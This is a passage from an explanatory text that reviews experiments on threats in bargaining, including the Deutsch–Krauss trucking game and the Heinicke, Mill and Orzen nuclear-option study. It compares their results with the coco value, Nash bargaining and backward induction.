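The theories described so far predict that a weapon changes nothing in a single encounter, changes only how the players divide the gains, or leads to fights, depending on what the players can commit to. Psychologists and economists have tested people in similar situations, usually for small sums of money, and the results don't fully match any of these predictions. Weapons tend to lower the players' combined payoff, and they often don't help even the people who hold them.

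### The trucking game

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1960. *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016), a textbook chapter, describes the rules. Women played in pairs, and each started with $4 and imagined owning a trucking company, either Acme or Bolt. A delivery earned 60 cents, minus 1 cent for every second it took. A player could take a long, winding road and lose 10 cents on the trip, or use a shorter main road. The main road was too narrow for two trucks to pass, so when they met, one had to back up.

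The pair did best by sharing the main road, but each player wanted to go first. Every minute of a stand-off cost each player as much as the delivery was worth. Either player could limit the loss to 10 cents by taking the long road.

Deutsch and Krauss then gave some players a gate with which they could close the main road to the other truck. They compared three versions of the game:

- **No gates.** The players soon learned to share the road, and on average each made a profit.
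- **Only Acme has a gate.** Both players made less money than players without gates. Acme lost less than Bolt.
- **Both have gates.** Stand-offs began immediately, and the players lost more than in either of the other versions.

Acme had a weapon that Bolt lacked, but still earned less than players did when neither side had one. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of binding threats, in which an extra option never makes a player worse off. For example, the coco value gives Ann 8 instead of 6 if only she is armed.

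Bolt's result is just as surprising, because the player without a gate did better than players did when both had one (*Negotiation In Psychology*, 2023). Under the coco value, Ben gets 4 if only Ann is armed and 5 if he is armed too, so he should want a weapon. But Bolt's own gate led to more stand-offs, and Bolt lost more from these than it gained from the gate.

The players made many trips, so a repeated game is a better model than a single encounter. The results fit Jessica Taylor's argument that a costly way to punish people adds bad equilibria without adding good ones, since players without gates were already sharing the road. But the players may not have been in any equilibrium at first, since in many cases they learned to deal with the gates and earned more as the game went on.

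### Letting the players talk

In a follow-up that Deutsch and Krauss published in 1962, letting the players talk to each other through headphones made no significant difference to their earnings. *Negotiation In Psychology* adds that pairs who talked more earned no more than pairs who talked less.

Deutsch also tried making the players talk. According to *The Face of Bargaining*, his 1961 article on these experiments, this improved results only when one player had a gate, not when both did.

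This counts against the argument that people who can talk will renegotiate their way out of mutual harm. The truckers had a better arrangement available and a channel for proposing it, but many didn't use the channel to agree on it. Deutsch thought this was partly because people need to maintain "face", meaning they don't want to look weak in front of others.

Both the content and the timing of communication affect how well players do. *Social Psychological Threat Research* (Ramsey, 1974), written for the US Office of Naval Research, reviews later versions of the experiment. In one, by Krauss and Deutsch, players did better if the researchers had told them beforehand to make fair proposals. Talking after a deadlock also worked better than talking before one, possibly because a player who has just lost money in a stand-off no longer expects the other to give way.

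Another experiment that Ramsey reviewed found that players who had lost face in front of an audience that mattered to them were more likely to retaliate against a threat. Schelling had recommended staking one's reputation in front of an audience to make threats believable, but the same audience can make the target less willing to comply.

### Problems with the gates

Deutsch and Krauss defined a threat as communicating an intention to do something harmful to another person, but closing a gate did more than communicate an intention. When Acme closed its gate, Bolt had to back up, and Acme could then reopen the gate and drive through. Acme could therefore benefit directly from closing the gate, even if this had no effect on Bolt's later behaviour.

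Unlike using a gate, Ann's attack always lowers her own payoff. Using a gate is closer to switching in Nash's Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gains by harming the other. The trucking game is therefore weak evidence about whether people carry out threats at a loss to themselves. It is better evidence about what happens when each player can take an advantage and the other can retaliate in kind.

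Peter Gumpert tried to separate the effects of threats and punishment in a 1967 study that Ramsey reviewed. He combined the ability to threaten with different levels of power to punish. Players with both powers made more threats, and their threats were more likely to be believed. They also became more competitive, reached worse bargains and earned less, even though credibility is supposed to help a threatener.

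Harvey Hornstein varied the size of the threats and how evenly the players shared the power to make them. Bargains were more profitable when the possible harm was smaller, which supports Schelling's advice to use the smallest threat that works. They were also more profitable when one player was much stronger than the other. Yet strong players threatened weak ones often, and threats became much rarer as the players approached equality. The number of threats is therefore a poor measure of the damage they do, perhaps because a weak player gives in to a threat that an equal would resist.

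Whether a threat causes a fight also depends on whether the target considers it legitimate. Ramsey reports that by 1973 Deutsch no longer considered the bad effects of threats inevitable. In the early experiments, players probably saw the gates as backing illegitimate demands, which provoked hostility. They might have accepted a threat from someone with higher status or a greater need. Harold Kelley also stressed legitimacy in his 1965 research. If this is right, people behave somewhat like the players who refuse only unfair demands, although they also care about who makes them.

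Later experiments have had mixed results. In some, threats made outcomes worse, while in others players used threats to signal and coordinate, and did better. A threat can help two drivers on a narrow road if it settles who goes first, because both are better off with a definite order than with more waiting.

### A weapon that hurts its owner

The experiment in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) is closer to Ann's attack. Two players, A and B, had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens. They could only send each other proposals, and the rules excluded an exactly equal split so that they couldn't settle on it at once. If they didn't agree, each got a disagreement payoff that both knew in advance.

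The experiment had three versions. In the baseline, neither player had a weapon. In the "Nuke" version, player B could respond to a failed negotiation by reducing A's payoff to 0 and B's own to 9. In the "Threat" version, B first had to activate the weapon and could do so during the negotiation. Activating it made a red frame flash on A's screen but didn't commit B to using it.

The researchers recruited 742 people online, and each played 11 rounds with changing partners. They paid each participant for one randomly chosen round, about $7 on average. A player in role A didn't learn until the end of the experiment whether B had used the weapon. B therefore gained nothing by using it, even in later rounds, and a selfish B would never do so. Those who did use it were probably not confused, because the researchers had excluded everyone who failed a test of the rules.

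Heinicke and colleagues avoided cycles of revenge by arming only one player, as in the game where Ann can attack and Ben can't.

The weapon always reduces the payoffs to (0, 9), so each player's loss from it depends on what they would otherwise have received. For the rounds in which agreement increased the total, Nash's theory would predict that the players split the gain over the ordinary disagreement point equally if B can't commit to using the weapon. If B can commit, they would equally split the gain over (0, 9) instead, whenever that is better for B.

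| Ordinary disagreement payoffs (A, B) | Weapon costs A | Weapon costs B | B's share, threat not binding | B's share, threat binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30, 30** | 30 | 21 | 50 | 54.5 |
| **40, 30** | 40 | 21 | 45 | 54.5 |
| **60, 30** | 60 | 21 | 35 | 54.5 |
| **30, 40** | 30 | 31 | 55 | 55 |
| **30, 60** | 30 | 51 | 65 | 65 |

A binding threat helps B most when A would otherwise be in a strong position. In the last two rows, the weapon would hurt B more than A, so it is worthless to B.

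The results match part of this pattern. Player A earned considerably less when B was armed, especially when A's ordinary position was strong. B earned slightly more in some situations, but overall B's earnings did not differ significantly from the baseline, so the players' joint payoff fell.

### Where the money went

Some of the loss came from B using the weapon. If the disagreement payoffs were 30 each, using it cut the total payoff from 60 to 9.

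The rest came from agreements that left the players with less in total than disagreeing would have. In some rounds, the disagreement payoffs were 60 each, so the players gave up a total of 120 to share 100. The weapon made agreements more common mainly in rounds where agreeing lowered the total or left it unchanged, and it didn't increase the number of agreements that raised the total.

These wasteful agreements help explain why B gained so little. Suppose A thinks there is a 25% chance of B using the weapon if they don't agree. Walking away is then worth 45 tokens to A instead of 60, so A would accept an offer of 46. B would get 54, so both would have less than the 60 they could each have had if B had let A walk away. To make more than 60, B has to leave A with less than 40, and a selfish A will accept that only if A thinks the chance of an attack is above one in three.

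The effects were stronger in the Threat version. Activating the weapon did help B in one case, when A was bargaining especially hard. Seeing the red frame made these A players more willing to compromise. This shouldn't happen if everyone is selfish and knows it, because a selfish B has no more reason to use an active weapon than an inactive one.

Heinicke and colleagues suggested that some people use the weapon because they care about their share of the total as well as the amount they get. In their model, a player who gets x while the other gets y has a utility of

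(x/(x + y))^θ × x^(1 − θ),

where θ measures spite and runs from 0 to 1. When the disagreement payoffs are 60 for A and 30 for B, the weapon costs B 21 tokens but raises B's share from a third to everything. B prefers to use it if θ is above about 0.52. When the payoffs are reversed, B has more to lose and θ must be above about 0.82.

People may also act in anger. The model allows for this by making choices random, with mistakes less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff. With Heinicke and colleagues' illustrative values, a spite parameter of 0.3 and a fairly high level of randomness, B would use the weapon after about 11% of failed negotiations in the first case and 0.8% in the second. The model therefore predicts that people are more likely to use a weapon when their ordinary prospects are poor.

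If the numbers in Ann's table were money, her attack would be much cheaper than this weapon. It would cost her 1 of her 6 but raise her share of the combined total from a half to five-sixths. She would prefer to attack if θ were above about 0.26, a level of spite that Heinicke and colleagues consider realistic. Ben's attack does less harm, so he would need a θ of about 0.45. But this kind of spite would lead Ann to attack without making a demand, because it doesn't depend on Ben having refused her anything. The experiment didn't allow such attacks, because B could use the weapon only after a negotiation had failed.

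### Retaliation and stubbornness

Ben's counter-threat wasn't credible in a single encounter, but experiments suggest that he might carry it out anyway. In "power-to-take" games, one player's decision affects how much money the other has, and the other can then pay to punish the first. Heinicke and colleagues cite several studies in which people paid to punish when they felt unfairly treated, as people do when they reject low offers in the ultimatum game.

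A willingness to retaliate can deter an attack only if the attacker expects retaliation. The trucking game shows what can happen when the attacker doesn't. Deutsch and Krauss had assumed that people who could make threats would do so, and that their targets would see this as hostile and then resist or make threats of their own. The results supported both assumptions. If retaliation had worked as a deterrent from the start, players should have left their gates open when both sides had one.

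There is also some evidence that people like the stubborn players in Abreu and Pearce's theory exist. In experiments where the sum to be divided shrinks with delay, some people reject an offer and then propose a division that would give them less than the offer they rejected. In ultimatum games, some proposers demand more than 80% of the money even after many rounds of practice, although responders reject such demands so often that a smaller demand would earn more.

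But the theory also requires some of these people to demand exactly what Nash's solution would give them, and a proposer who demands 80% out of greed or optimism isn't doing that.

### Which predictions held

The theory of binding threats correctly predicted that a weapon shifts the division in its holder's favour. Acme, which had the weapon, lost less than Bolt, and in the later experiment the armed player's earnings held steady while the unarmed player lost money. Other experiments also support the more basic claim that players with better disagreement payoffs get better agreements. But Heinicke and colleagues note that irrelevant differences can shift agreements too, such as who did better at an earlier, unrelated task. The equal-gains rule does not account for such effects.

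The experiments contradicted the coco value's prediction that threats waste nothing. The players' total payoff fell when one of them had a weapon, and in the trucking game it fell further when both did. The players had no umpire to enforce their threats or agreements, so these results don't refute Nash, but they do mean that the coco value is a poor forecast for people in the same position. If only Ann were armed, the experiments suggest that Ben would end up below 6 and Ann would stay close to 6, rather than the (8, 4) that the coco value gives.

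Backward induction also predicted behavior poorly. It implies that, in a single encounter, a weapon that would leave its user worse off should change nothing. In the experiments, such weapons changed the agreements people made, and some people used them.

The theory doesn't predict a single rate of conflict, because the rate depends on how much the players demand. But even when they had no weapons, Roth's pairs sometimes failed to agree, so a prediction of no conflict is clearly wrong. Smaller threats improved bargaining, as did demands that the other side considered legitimate, while adding a second gate made it worse.
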